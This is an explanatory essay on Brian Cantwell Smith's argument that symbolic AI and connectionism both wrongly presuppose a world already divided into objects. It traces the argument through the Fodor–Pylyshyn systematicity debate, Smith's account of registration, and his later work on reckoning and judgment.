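# Brian Cantwell Smith's "One Hundred Billion Lines of C++" and its critique of symbolic and connectionist AI

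## The debate over symbols and networks, and Smith's view of objects by 1996

In "One Hundred Billion Lines of C++", a short essay from the 1990s, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1950–2025) argued that the two rival schools of artificial intelligence both wrongly assumed that the world comes already divided into discrete objects. One school, symbolic AI, represents knowledge as structured symbols and reasons by applying rules to them. The other, connectionism, models thought with networks of simple units joined by weighted connections, and sets the weights by training.

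Smith came to the subject from programming. His 1982 doctoral thesis at MIT was about languages in which a program can inspect and change its own workings. He worked at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center and at Stanford before turning to philosophy because of difficulties in building a theory of computation.

### Symbols and weights

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, gave symbolic AI its best-known formulation in 1976. They held that intelligence consists in manipulating symbols, and that a physical machine able to do this has what general intelligence requires. Smolensky (1988), a connectionist, noted in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* that the symbols in this approach both refer to things outside the system, much as English words do, and serve as the items that the program moves, compares and rewrites.

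In a symbolic system, the expression for "A and B" contains the expression for "A" as a part. To infer "A" from "A and B", the system applies a rule that lets it write down P from any expression of the form "P and Q". The rule does not use the meanings of P and Q, so it works on "it is cold and it is dark" the first time the system encounters that sentence.

A connectionist network has no expressions of this kind and no rules that apply to them. Each unit holds a number, its activation, and each connection carries another number, its weight. The influence of one unit on another is the activation of the first times the weight of the connection between them. A unit typically adds up the influences that reach it and switches on if the total passes a threshold. For unit j the total is

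total for j = Σᵢ (activation of i × weight from i to j)

Suppose two input units feed one output unit, both weights are 0.6, and the threshold is 1. If both inputs are 1, the total is 1.2 and the output unit switches on. If only one input is 1, the total is 0.6 and the output unit stays off. These three units compute "and". If both weights are raised to 1.1, they compute "or". Because changing only the weights changes what the network computes, connectionists usually regard the weights as the place where its knowledge lies, and the weights do the job that the program does in an ordinary computer.

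A learning procedure sets the weights, so no one has to pick them by hand. In training, the network receives sample inputs paired with the right outputs, and the procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to the right ones. Larger networks also have "hidden" units between input and output, and no one specifies what those units represent. Smolensky thought that much of the approach's appeal was that networks in effect program themselves.

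### The dispute of 1988

By the second half of the 1980s connectionism was in fashion. The most systematic attack on it came in 1988, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. They began by arguing that connectionists and supporters of symbolic AI agree that minds have states which represent the world. A connectionist who labels a node in a network with some feature of a cube is as committed to representation as any programmer. In their view, the two camps differ over whether these representations have parts, in the way that a sentence has words, and over whether mental processes respond to those parts.

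The standard argument that thoughts have parts was that people can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences, which a finite mind could do only by building them from a finite stock of pieces. Leading connectionists doubted that human thought is unlimited in this way, so Fodor and Pylyshyn offered an argument with a weaker premise. They observed that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and they called this property of thought systematicity. Real speakers' command of English is systematic too, unlike that of someone who had memorised an enormous phrase book, who could learn any line without learning the next. The obvious explanation is that the two sentences consist of the same words in a pattern (noun phrase, verb, noun phrase) that the speaker has mastered. If thought is systematic too, then thoughts must also consist of shared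 parts.

The explanation also assumes compositionality, which means that the parts of an expression and the way they combine determine its meaning. This requires each part to mean roughly the same thing wherever it occurs. "Brown cow" is true of exactly the things that are brown and are cows, because "brown" keeps its meaning inside the phrase. Idioms are an exception, since knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" is little help to a foreigner who hears that the man kicked the bucket.

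A network can have these properties, but Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that nothing about networks as such guarantees them. A designer can include a node for "John loves the girl" and leave out any node for "the girl loves John". They also considered a subtler scheme, in which the thought is a set of features: John-as-lover, loving, the-girl-as-loved. If each feature is a primitive, they replied, then John-as-lover is no more related to John-as-loved than to the feature of having a handle, so the scheme doesn't explain why someone who can think one thought can also think the other. They accepted that a designer could wire up a network to behave as a symbol system, but on their view such a network is only the machinery on which a symbolic mind runs.

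The philosopher Brian McLaughlin later put the challenge as a dilemma in *Systematicity redux* (2009). He argued that connectionists who cannot explain systematicity have no adequate theory of how the mind is organised, while those who explain it by implementing a "language of thought", an inner system of symbols, have no alternative to that hypothesis.

How much this proves depends on how systematic thought is, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper supported that premise more with examples than with data. The examples from human speakers are convincing. The paper also claimed that an animal able to learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle could learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that this is an empirical question and said they were prepared to bet on the answer.

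Smolensky's paper of the same year defends the position they were attacking, though it was not written as a reply to theirs. He placed the real processing of the mind below the level of symbols. In his "subsymbolic" theory, a concept is represented by the activity of many units, each standing for something finer than the concept, instead of by a single symbol. The network also carries out many small numerical operations where a symbolic program would perform one discrete operation, such as fetching an item from memory. It satisfies many soft constraints at once, and at a higher level of description it may behave very nearly as if it followed hard rules. Smolensky therefore considered the symbolic account an approximation to the underlying processing. He was impatient with the compromise of using networks as a fast way to run conventional AI programs, because he thought it missed the challenge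 that networks posed.

The two sides disagreed strongly about compositionality. Fodor and Pylyshyn quote Smolensky as saying that one would get quite a different representation of coffee from "can with coffee" than from "tree with coffee" or "man with coffee". They held that a constituent that changes with its context cannot explain what constituents are supposed to explain. Smolensky replied that they had overlooked distributed representations, in which a pattern over many units represents something, and that mental states built from such patterns do have constituents. He thought connectionists should look for new mathematical forms for notions such as constituent structure rather than implement the old ones. He also called it "far from clear" that the networks of the day had the computational power for high-level cognitive tasks.

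The debate was about how a mind holds its representations. Both sides took for granted the objects that a symbol or a pattern of activity stands for, such as John, the girl and the coffee. Smith wanted to know how there come to be such objects to represent.

### Reading back what one has put in

Smith's fullest answer of the decade is *On the Origin of Objects* (1996), a book of metaphysics that grew out of computer science. In a long review, *Extruding Intentionality from the Metaphysical Flux*, the philosopher Josefa Toribio (1999) quotes a footnote in which Smith says that philosophers traditionally treat representation as independent of ontology, the account of what exists. Smith offers the rest of the book as a proposal about what follows if they are wrong.

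Programmers need a list of objects, properties and relations before they can formalise anything. According to Holliday's *New Philosophy for a New Millennium*, a set of notes on the book, Smith had found that some distinction he made at the outset always ended up hampering him, even in a program that dealt only with mathematics. He wanted to draw distinctions as the work required. He reasoned that if treating objects as having fixed identities, whatever anyone's purposes, caused this much trouble even in arithmetic, it would be still less adequate elsewhere.

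Smith also thought that theorists of computation usually consider a program and its subject matter but leave out the process, the actual running of the program. He held that what makes something a particular program or representation depends partly on facts outside the machine, including the practices of the people who use it. Toribio compares this to the queen in chess. What makes a piece a queen depends on the game, so studying the wood won't reveal it.

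This leads to Smith's idea of an inscription error. A theorist first builds assumptions about what exists into a computational system or theory, usually without noticing. The theorist then treats those assumptions, or their consequences, as independent findings about it.

Toribio gives the example of AM, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that seemed to do mathematics very successfully. Lenat later conceded that it succeeded mostly because LISP, the programming language he wrote it in, already had a good deal of mathematics implicit in it. Lenat went on to lead Cyc, a project to record common sense as a vast number of explicit statements, and Smith published a critique of Cyc in 1991, "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia". Cyc is a likely place to find inscription errors, because its builders have to choose their categories, and decide what counts as one thing of each kind, before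 they can enter the first statement, and all the system's later conclusions will use those categories.

Nobody can build a system or a theory without inscribing something. The mistake, Holliday says, is failing to see how far the result depends on what was inscribed. Smith turned this into a rule of method, the principle of irreduction, which gives no assumption a privileged place from the start. Anyone who relies on a category should be able to say where it came from and how they got from there to their present use of it, and should acknowledge what it leaves out.

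### Registration

The category most tempting to take for granted is the object, along with the split between a subject who thinks and an object thought about. Smith chose "registration" as a neutral word for what happens before that split. By registering something, he means to "parse, make sense of as, find there to be" or take the world as being a certain way. The word covers more than an individual's perception, since people also register what is not in front of them, and a whole community of speakers or scientists can share the work.

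Smith's plainest example is the weather. Someone who says "it is raining" has registered something about the world, and may be right or wrong about it, but has not picked out any object that rains, since the "it" stands for nothing. Smith called raining a feature, and kept the word "property" for ways of being that need an object to have them, as redness needs a red thing. The rain is still particular, in that it falls here and now. But it lacks individuality, which Smith explained as whatever lets us count things and tell one from another. Someone who goes on to speak of a storm, the second this month and the same one that flooded the valley on Tuesday, needs some standard for where one storm stops and another begins. Holliday reports another example from the book, in which the Count of Monte Cristo, thrown into the sea in a sack, registers the sea without individuating it.

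Smith denied that physics supplies the standard. Physical law, as he read it, governs forces, fields and positions, and nothing in it marks off a table as one thing. He agreed that physicists need individual objects in order to calculate, but he attributed this to physicists as knowers and not to what their laws describe. This is what he meant by his remark that "there are no physical objects". Toribio explains that Smith was not denying that something in the world corresponds to our talk of tables.

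Smith derived this standard from the ability to keep track of a thing after losing contact with it. An ordinary sunflower follows the sun because sunlight drives its movement, so it stops tracking when a cloud comes over. Smith imagined a super-sunflower that keeps turning a quarter of a degree a minute while the sun is hidden, so that it faces the right way when the light returns. A mechanism in the plant must now drive the movement, and it can get it wrong because nothing guarantees that it will match the sun's real path. Simple tracking does not count as registration, which requires staying coordinated with a thing across such gaps in contact. Across these gaps, a patch of the world gradually comes to count as one lasting thing, and the side that compensates for the lost contact becomes a subject. Smith called the two sides an "s-region" and an "o-region" at this early stage, because calling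 them "subject" and "object" already would have been an inscription error of his own.

The plant is fictional, and the example shows at most how something like reference could begin, not that the objects of human life began that way. Smith presented the whole account as one metaphysical story that meets his requirements, and did not claim it was the only one.

### Neither found nor invented

Smith meant this as a path between two familiar views. Naive realism holds that objects and their boundaries already exist, and that the task of a mind or a science is to find them. Smith kept the realist conviction that there is more to the world than us, but rejected the idea that the world comes already divided in a single correct way. He also objected to calling the world "external", because people are part of it and there is nothing outside the world as a whole for it to be external to.

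Pure constructivism is the view that we make objects up through our language, interests and institutions. Smith took a great deal from it. He included instruments, documents and social practices in the activity that stabilises an object, and he was willing to call objects cultural, political and historical through and through. But he held that objects resist our full control, and that we cannot stabilise just any stretch of the world by deciding to. Counting rain, for example, does not make it a countable thing. As Holliday puts Smith's position, it is a brute fact about the world that some stretches can be stabilised and others cannot.

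The path is complete only if Smith's objects and properties can be stable enough for systematic thought, an issue that goes back to 1988. The symbolic side held that such thought needs parts stable enough to keep their meaning from one combination to the next. For Smith, objects and properties are achievements that are never completely stable. Toribio found it hard to see how they could become stable enough for formal inference, and doubted that Smith had the resources to explain it. Smith's answer was that people individuate properties and relations as they do ordinary things, by separating them out, stabilising them and keeping track of them across gaps. Toribio called this simple but disappointing. Some connectionists had dealt with a similar difficulty by building hybrids, with symbols on top of a network.

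## The essay's argument, step by step

Smith published the essay a year after *On the Origin of Objects*. In *Computational Reflections*, his posthumous book on the foundations of computing, he writes that it appeared in Lehigh University's Cog Sci News in 1997. C++ is a general-purpose programming language that was in wide commercial use at the time.

The conclusion, that symbolic AI and connectionism make the same mistake about objects, depends on three premises (the wording and order are not Smith's):

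1. People who build symbolic systems start from a fixed stock of objects, properties and relations.
2. People who build connectionist networks do so too, even though their networks contain no symbols for those things.
3. The world does not come with such a stock.

Smith had defended the third premise in his 1996 book with his account of registration. The first two are about how AI researchers work, so readers can check them against the systems those researchers built.

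Ordinary software also bears on the dispute because both schools relied on a view of what ordinary computers do when they explained how they differed.

### Logical sentences and ordinary programs

Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that processing in a network is strikingly unlike what happens when a conventional machine computes something. Their connectionist opponents agreed. In *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2001) recalls that David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their collaborators, whose two volumes launched the connectionist revival in 1986, argued that the mind was much less like a computer than he had supposed. The two sides disagreed about whether the mind works like a conventional computer, but both took "conventional" and "symbolic" to mean much the same.

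The equation goes back to Newell and Simon. Smith quotes Newell recalling that the engineers and mathematicians responsible for early computers insisted that the machines processed only numbers. Newell and Simon replied that computers manipulate symbols and that the computers' use of numbers was incidental. Smith applauded this view because it allowed a machine's states to stand for anything, such as employees or delayed flights. Nearly all software is symbolic in this broad sense. But the 1988 argument used a narrower sense, which excludes most software because it requires symbols to combine into compositional, sentence-like expressions.

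For example, a logical system for hospital records might store three sentences: Ann is a patient, Ann is in ward 3, and every patient in ward 3 is infectious. A general rule of inference then yields "Ann is infectious". If someone adds that Bob is a patient and is not infectious, the system can also infer, without any new code, that Bob is not in ward 3.

A C++ programmer would more likely define a type of record called Patient, with slots for a name, a ward number and an infection marker, and then write an instruction to set the marker to 1 in every record whose ward slot holds a 3. Ann ends up with the right marker, but the machine's memory holds no sentence about her, only a 3 in a certain slot. That 3 means "ward 3" because of the slot it is in and the instructions that use it. In another slot it might be the number of her children. The program also can't work out where Bob isn't unless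 the programmer writes another instruction for that.

The instruction itself, "Set the marker to 1," is not a sentence of logic either, because it is neither true nor false. Arthur Burks, a computer pioneer, pointed out in 1950 that traditional logic dealt only with declarative sentences, which are true or false, while machine-language programs consist of imperatives.

Fodor and Pylyshyn object that nothing in a network guarantees systematicity, and the same objection applies to this program. If each patient's record has a slot for the patient's doctor, the program can record that Dr Lee treats Ann, but it can't record that Ann treats Dr Lee unless somebody has also created a doctor's record for Ann and a patient's record for Lee.

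The text of a C++ program is compositional, since what "ward + 1" means depends on "ward", "+" and "1". But only the instructions the programmer writes must have this structure, and the records that the running program uses need not. A programmer could also write a fully systematic logical reasoner in C++, but that systematicity would belong to the reasoner, not to C++.

Smith argues that even the line between instructions and data depends on how people interpret the machine. He imagines a memory divided into two parts, one for the program and one for the data. Changing either part will generally change what the computer does. We describe a change to the data part as running the same program on different data, and a change to the program part as running a different program on the same data, but he says that nothing in the bit patterns themselves warrants the distinction. If he is right, inspecting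 the hardware won't settle whether a computer is manipulating symbols in the narrow sense.

### Would Fodor and Pylyshyn care?

They have a good reason not to, because their claim was about minds, and most commercial software doesn't model anybody's mind. They only need computer science to show that a physical machine can run a system of structured symbols, which nobody disputes. The amount of other software doesn't affect that, though it is large. The introduction to *Programming Language Cultures* gives an estimate of 220 billion lines still running on mainframes in Cobol, an older business language, with a disproportionate share at banks and other financial firms.

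In 1990, *Programming Paradigms*, a column in a programmers' magazine, made a related point about the dispute. It accepted Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that a theory of cognitive architecture should explain an organism's representational states. It added that in computer science, the choice of level is a matter of technique. Coding a large system as a single unit in machine language would make it as fast as possible, but no one does this, because programmers need intermediate structure to manage large programs. The way programmers divide their programs is a poor basis for inferring how evolution arranged a brain.

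Ordinary software undermines the idea that symbolic and connectionist AI are the only two options. If the hospital program is neither a set of logical sentences nor a trained network, then rejecting sentences in the head does not show that the mind is unlike a computer, and someone who believes that thinking is computation does not have to accept a language of thought. I think this is a real but modest result. It widens the choice of architectures without favouring any of them, and the systematicity of human thought still needs explaining.

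Smith had long wanted theories of computing to fit what programmers do. Henry Thompson, a colleague from Xerox, writes in the foreword to *Computational Reflections* that Smith first worked as a programmer for physics laboratories, writing machine code to run experiments and gather data. He later went to MIT to study the politics of technology, but left that field for computer science because the computing that social scientists were criticising was not the computing he knew from practice. He called the latter "computation in the wild", a phrase he kept using. Rapaport (2010), in his notes *Brian Cantwell Smith on "What Is Computing?"*, reports that a 2002 paper by Smith treats computing as an empirical subject that includes every aspect of how people use computers.

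### The first premise: a record for each patient

The hospital program contains no logical sentences, but it still depends on ready-made objects. Before the programmer can write the first instruction, someone has to decide what counts as one patient. Does a baby get a record at birth, or only if it needs treatment? If a woman returns under a married name, is that a second patient? Is a patient who moves to another hospital in the same group still the same patient, with the same record? Hospital staff settle these questions, and sometimes change their minds about them, outside the program, which is built on their answers.

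The logical version has the same problem, since using the name "Ann" assumes that there is one person to name. The two complaints about symbolic AI are therefore independent. Replacing all the sentences with records doesn't remove the assumption that the world comes neatly divided into objects, and a philosopher could accept that assumption while denying that ordinary software consists of sentences.

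Symbolic AI also has clear cases, such as SHRDLU, a program that worked in a simulated world of blocks (Eliasmith and Bechtel, 2003, *Symbolic versus Subsymbolic Computation and Representation*). Terry Winograd created both the program and the blocks. SHRDLU never had to determine where one block ended and the next began, because the simulation already listed them separately. Smith knew this style of work firsthand, because Winograd had invited him to Xerox in the 1970s to help develop a language for representing knowledge.

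The premise is therefore a fair description of how people built such systems, but it is less clear that they were making a mistake. A defender of symbolic AI can reply that perception sorts the scene into objects and reasoning starts from there, so a theory of reasoning need not explain the sorting. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is compatible with this division of labour, since it concerns what a mind can do with the thought of John once it has that thought.

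The reply works if the sorting is over before the reasoning starts, but in the hospital it often isn't. A clerk who finds two records with the same date of birth and similar names has to reason about whether there are two patients or one, and the answer changes what there is to reason about. If much of ordinary thought is like this, identifying objects can't be left to an earlier stage. A symbolic system can represent some of these doubts, for instance with a rule for merging records, but only if its designer anticipated that kind of doubt.

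### The second premise: Hinton's family trees

A connectionist might expect to escape the charge, since no one tells a network's hidden units what to represent. A network that Geoffrey Hinton described in 1986, in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, is a good test because it shows both how much a network can find for itself and what its designer has to supply. (The choice of example is not Smith's.)

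Hinton drew up two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The network had to complete facts about these people. Given Colin and "has aunt", for example, it had to switch on the output units for Colin's aunts. The input layer had one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of the 12 relationships, such as father, wife and nephew. To ask about Colin, Hinton switched on Colin's unit and left the other 23 people's units off.

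The input for a person then passed through a layer of only six hidden units. That was too few for each of the 24 people to have their own unit, so the network had to learn to represent each person by a pattern over the six.

The two trees contain 104 facts of this kind. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them and tested it on the other four, and did this twice from different starting weights. It got all four right the first time and three the second. The test was very small, but a lookup table would have got none of the four right.

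One hidden unit came to separate the English people from the Italians, another reflected a person's generation, and another the branch of the family. No input unit stood for any of these features. In the input, Colin was no more similar to his sister than to an Italian grandfather. Hinton had used one input unit per person so that any similarities between people would have to be learned.

So the second premise is half right about this network. The network learned the properties it used to sort people, whereas a symbolic programmer would have had to write them in. But Hinton had divided the domain into 24 people and 12 relationships before training began. Training could not merge two of the people into one if they were the same man under different names, and adding a twenty-fifth person would have required a new input unit.

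As in this toy problem about names, a network that starts from an image can depend on ready-made objects, even though its input contains none. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits from postal codes, using a 16 by 16 grid of light and dark points as input. But earlier processing had cut each digit out of the code and scaled it to fit the grid, and the network had ten output units, one for each digit. The designers had supplied the ready-made objects through the preparation of the data and the list of permitted answers.

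Smolensky's theory, in which the pattern for coffee varies with its surroundings, is a harder case. In *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, Chalmers (1992) distinguishes symbolic from subsymbolic systems by the level at which they compute. In symbolic AI, a program manipulates the same items that we take to refer to things in the world. In a subsymbolic system, computation happens at a lower level, among units that need not refer to anything individually, and only patterns over many units refer to things.

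This changes a good deal about what is in the head, because it denies the single fixed inner item for coffee that symbolic AI needs. But to say that the pattern varies from one cup to another, the theorist still has to count all the variants as patterns for coffee, and takes the coffee itself as given. Smolensky could reply that he was describing a mind and did not have to explain what coffee is. That reply repeats the symbolic school's division of labour. It suggests that the second premise does apply to subsymbolic theory, but shows only that the theory leaves something out, not that it is false. To show that the omission is an error, Smith needs the third premise, and that premise has to make a difference to how minds work.

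### The Dreyfus brothers' earlier argument

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, had come close to this in 1988 with *Making a Mind Versus Modelling the Brain*. They traced symbolic AI to an old philosophical assumption that understanding a domain means having a theory of it, made up of elements that stay the same in every context and rules that relate them. This approach had worked for simulated blocks, but the brothers thought it was failing for everyday life, where people rely on skills and a background of shared practices. They doubted that there was a theory of common sense for programmers to write down.

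They viewed networks more favourably. A network can learn to respond correctly to examples without anyone having a theory of the domain, and its hidden units need not correspond to features a person would recognise. If everyday skill isn't a theory, a model of it should have these properties. Hinton's network fits this description only partly, because although nobody gave it a theory of kinship, some of its hidden units were easy to interpret.

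Their doubt was about generalisation. A network trained on examples has to treat new cases as the same kind as old ones, and there are always many ways to do that. If it generalises in a way its designers did not expect, it may have picked up a different similarity from the one they had in mind. The designers can restrict the network so that it generalises as they would, but then part of the intelligence is theirs. The brothers suspected that a network would share our sense of what is similar only if it shared much else with us, including human needs and something like a human body.

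This is close to Smith's complaint, since the designers' sense of what belongs together is one of the things they may build in without noticing. But the brothers' main charge was that skill is not theory, and one can accept that while believing that chairs and hammers are already there before anyone uses them. The charge gives no reason to treat the two schools alike, and the brothers didn't. They thought connectionism had avoided symbolic AI's central mistake and faced a difficult problem of its own. Smith gives networks less credit, because learning the family trees without a theory of kinship does not explain how the subject matter came to be divided into 24 people.

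## From the essay to "The Promise of Artificial Intelligence" and "Computational Reflections"

Smith returned to the two schools in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), twenty-two years after the essay. Their fortunes had changed completely by then. He called symbolic AI the first wave and AI based on machine learning, above all deep learning, the second. Deep learning trains networks with many layers of hidden units on very large amounts of data. These networks descend from those connectionists built in the 1980s.

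### Why the first wave failed

Smith's four reasons concerned the brain, perception, knowledge and ontology. Brains run enormous numbers of slow cells in parallel, while a typical symbolic program takes one fast step after another. Perception turned out to be much harder than researchers had expected when they concentrated on reasoning. Explicit knowledge depends on a background of tacit understanding that nobody can write down as a list of facts, as the Dreyfus brothers had argued.

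A believer in symbolic AI could accept all this and carry on with parallel hardware, better vision and a longer list of facts. Lenat's Cyc project tried the longer list, setting out to record common sense. According to *Insanely Complicated, Hopelessly Inadequate*, a review of Smith's book in the London Review of Books, the project collected more than 24 million facts in over a thousand person-years of work, without the hoped-for advance in machine understanding.

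Smith's ontological reason suggests why a longer list might not help. In a passage quoted in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022), he describes the ontology of the first wave as "formal", meaning that it takes the world to consist of "discrete, well-defined, mesoscale objects exemplifying properties and standing in unambiguous relations". (Mesoscale objects are middle-sized ones, such as tables and patients.) Smith thought that most of the world is not like this, but if it were, a programmer could pair each symbol with one object or property, and logic would lead from true sentences only to other true sentences.

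The builders of Cyc ran into the difficulty with Martin Luther's burning of a papal bull, an example from a 2006 paper about the system. They had to separate a social event, which Luther and his followers attended, from a combustion event, which destroyed a document. They also had to represent the attack on the pope's authority. A church historian and a fire inspector would divide the burning into different events. A system that has to serve both needs both divisions and some account of how they fit together, and another user may need a third division.

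Logic can also go wrong when every step is valid. The London reviewer, who works in medical computing, describes a standard terminology that classes arteries as soft tissue. This is reasonable if "soft tissue" means anything that isn't bone. But it follows that an aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery, is a disorder of soft tissue, which is an odd classification. A terminologist can fix this by splitting the category, but someone has to notice the problem first, and a program that has only the categories has no basis for questioning them. The reviewer's lesson from Smith is that people get by because they know their ideas are imperfect.

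### The islands of Georgian Bay

Smith's own example is a pair of pictures of Georgian Bay in Ontario, where he had an island. One is a map, on which every island has a clear outline. The other is an aerial photograph that also shows the rock under the water. In the photograph it is hard to say where an island ends or exactly how many there are.

Two rocks on the same shoal may form one island when the water is low and two when it is high. A cartographer can get an exact number of islands by adopting a rule, for instance that an island must stay dry all year and be at least ten metres across. A sailor worried about hitting rocks would want a different rule and get a different number. The rocks exist whichever rule is used, and both the cartographer and the sailor can miscount.

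Smith thought it almost completely inappropriate to call "island" a vague word, as many philosophers would. To him the example showed that the world has more detail than any set of clear concepts can capture. Phenomenologists, who study experience from the first-person point of view, had been more alert to this richness than analytic philosophers, who emphasize logic. But Smith held that it belongs to the world and not only to our experience, and that it would be there whoever was looking.

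The picture is also an analogy for concepts. The rock above the waterline corresponds to what we have concepts for, and the submerged rock to the detail they leave out. A symbolic reasoner works with the map. From "A is north of B" and "B is north of C", it can infer that A is north of C. But if the map leaves out the underwater rock, the reasoner cannot infer that A and B are tips of the same ridge. The London reviewer concludes that the challenge for AI is to build the map from the photograph.

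### Why networks did better

In Smith's account, second-wave systems start from something like a photograph. They look for weak correlations among huge numbers of variables, such as the brightness of each point in the image, whereas symbolic programs used strong relations among a few concepts.

A calculation with illustrative numbers (not Smith's) shows why this can work. Suppose a program has to decide whether a picture shows a dog, using 101 independent clues that are each right only 55 per cent of the time. One clue is almost worthless, but a majority vote of all 101 is right about 84 per cent of the time, and a vote of 1,001 such clues is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A programmer writing rules about dogs would never have bothered with any of these clues, most of which would have no name. Real image points are not independent, so a network has to learn how to combine them,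 but using a great deal of weak evidence still helps.

A network of this kind can also keep unnamed detail and use it later, without having to identify objects early on. Smith took the success of such systems, and the failure of symbolic ones, as evidence against Descartes's view that understanding must rest on "clear and distinct" ideas.

The success of neural networks in a domain doesn't by itself show that the domain lacks discrete objects. Networks improved partly because digital data became plentiful and computing became cheap. They are also extremely good at chess, which has the ontology that Smith denied to the world at large. A chessboard has 64 squares, at most 32 pieces, and no doubtful cases.

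The record of symbolic AI is better evidence for Smith because it was uneven. Symbolic programs did well at chess and with simulated blocks, and badly at recognising faces and at common sense. One would expect this if someone had to divide up the domain for them first. But everyday life is also far bigger and more varied than a chessboard, which could explain some of the failures without any metaphysics.

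### Objects as an achievement

Smith called the division of the world into discrete objects "an achievement of intelligence, not a premise" from which intelligence can start. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell (2026) quotes this in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, along with his demand that AI explain objects, properties and relations instead of assuming them.

This answers the defence of symbolic AI in which perception sorts a scene into objects and reasoning then takes over. Smith could agree that reasoning often starts with objects already identified, but he thought that registration, or making the world intelligible in terms of objects, was the most important task of intelligence. If so, a theory that starts after registration would cover only the easier part.

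Smith wanted a system to do more than pick out the dog in a photograph. He wanted it to take the dog *as* an object, distinct from the system's own picture of it. Between the two waves, some researchers had argued that intelligence depends on a body and its surroundings, an approach often called "4E", for embodied, embedded, extended and enacted. Smith thought this was important, but he didn't think that putting a system in direct contact with things would be enough.

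Smith gives the example of a computer copying a file to a USB stick. Just before the copying starts, a trickster swaps the stick for another, so the computer copies the file to the wrong one. Smith objects that the computer has no way to treat this case differently from one in which no swap happened. It can deal with whatever stick is plugged in, but it cannot pick out the particular stick the user meant.

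Checking the stick's serial number would let the computer catch this trickster, but not one who had copied the number as well. The computer would still be dealing with whatever fits a description, though a longer one. A good enough duplicate would fool a person too. But if Smith is right, the person meant one particular stick all along, and on learning of the swap would see that the file had gone to the wrong one. Smith thought that representation exists to keep a system answerable to things beyond its immediate causal reach, with the help of many social practices. The super-sunflower of 1996, which kept turning while the sun was behind a cloud, was a first step in that direction.

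The book's main distinction, between reckoning and judgment, builds on this. Reckoning is skill at calculation, which Smith attributed to both waves of AI in *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk on the book's theme. Judgment is "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". Smith did not expect better calculation to turn into judgment because of his claim about objects. To take something as an object, a system must allow that its representation of the thing could be wrong, and must defer to the world when the two disagree. Smith added that the difference between right and wrong has to matter to the system itself, which he thought required commitments and something at stake. The argument is weakest where it moves from being correctable to caring, because a thermostat corrects itself without caring about anything, and Smith has to show that a much more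 capable system could not also correct itself without caring. Keer found it hard to tell how much of "judgment" was a specific theory of representation and how much was a sketch of a future one, especially since Smith also wanted the word to suggest wisdom, prudence and even virtue.

### What changed after 1997

Much of this repeats what Smith held in the 1990s, including that objects result from registration and that symbolic AI wrongly takes them as its starting point. The 2019 book adds evidence from the history of the field. In 1997 neither school had won, so his case rested on metaphysics and on how researchers worked. By 2019 he could point to decades of disappointment in symbolic AI and a run of striking successes in connectionism. The book also has a moral purpose. Smith wrote that he was terrified that people would rely on reckoning where a situation called for judgment, and that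 they would be so impressed by reckoning that they would come to expect less of human thought.

Smith seems to have reversed his view of neural networks. In the essay, he argues that connectionists make the same mistake about objects as the symbolic school. In "The Promise of Artificial Intelligence", he argues that deep learning works because it doesn't start from a world already divided into objects.

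Later networks explain part of the change. Hinton's 1986 family-tree network had its people built in, whereas the image networks of the 2010s started from millions of photographs, many of them cluttered, and had to pick out the objects in them, such as a dog in a furnished room.

But the idea was not new. Smolensky had argued in 1988 that most cognition happens below the level of concepts, and LeCun's network was recognizing digits in images a year later. Smith could have given networks the same credit in 1997. His view of objects stayed the same, but he most likely changed his mind about what such networks could do once he had seen them do it.

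The reversal is also smaller because the essay criticizes what researchers assume, while the book praises what trained networks represent. Both judgments can be right about the same system. The network that made deep learning famous in 2012, for example, sorted photographs into 1,000 categories that people had chosen before training began. Its hidden layers could hold far more detail than those labels, but its answers were limited to them. In 2019, Smith located the trouble with second-wave systems at this step, where people force the systems' rich patterns back into a small set of concepts. LeCun's network had done the same thing on a smaller scale, with ten output units.

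*The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* again groups symbolic and connectionist AI together, arguing that neither has built a system that can take an object as an object.

### What programmers build

The essay's other complaint was that both schools understood ordinary computing poorly. In *Computational Reflections* (MIT Press, May 2026), Smith extended this complaint to computer science itself. He argued that the field's theories do not adequately account for what programmers understand about their own work, and that it needs a new theoretical framework.

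His doubts went back to KRL, the knowledge representation language he had worked on at Xerox. He tried to describe KRL's own data structures in KRL, which made KRL's developers much more aware of inconsistencies in the language. The attempt also led him to the idea he called reflection, in which some of a system's data are about other parts of the system and affect how it runs. Anyone who builds such a system has to distinguish signs from what they signify, because both are now inside the machine. Smith found that computer scientists regularly confused them. He tried to correct the confusion in the reflective language he designed for his doctorate, but later decided that his corrections were not fundamental enough.

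Arithmetic shows how easy the confusion is. When people say that a computer adds 7 and 5, the machine is working on numerals, which are physical states that stand for numbers. Numbers themselves are abstract, so no machine can manipulate them directly. The number twelve has no digits, but its decimal numeral has two and its binary numeral, 1100, has four. On a classical view, Smith wrote, computers are numeral crunchers, not number crunchers. He traced the point to the first line of the paper that founded the subject, where Alan Turing defines computable numbers by their "expressions as a decimal".

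Smith therefore described computing as an interplay of meaning and mechanism. A programmer looks for a mechanism that a machine can carry out and that meets a goal defined by what the machine's states mean. In the hospital program, the goal is to mark the infectious patients, and the mechanism changes one slot wherever another slot holds a 3. Unless that 3 means ward 3, the program can't be right or wrong about any patient. Smith thought standard theory dealt with the mechanism and almost completely ignored the meaning.

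Theorists can reasonably answer that the number of steps a sorting method needs is the same whether the list contains patients or flights, so they lose nothing by ignoring what the list contains. That answer holds for many results, but it doesn't help a theorist who wants to say what computing is, because we can't even say that a machine is adding without taking its states to stand for numbers.

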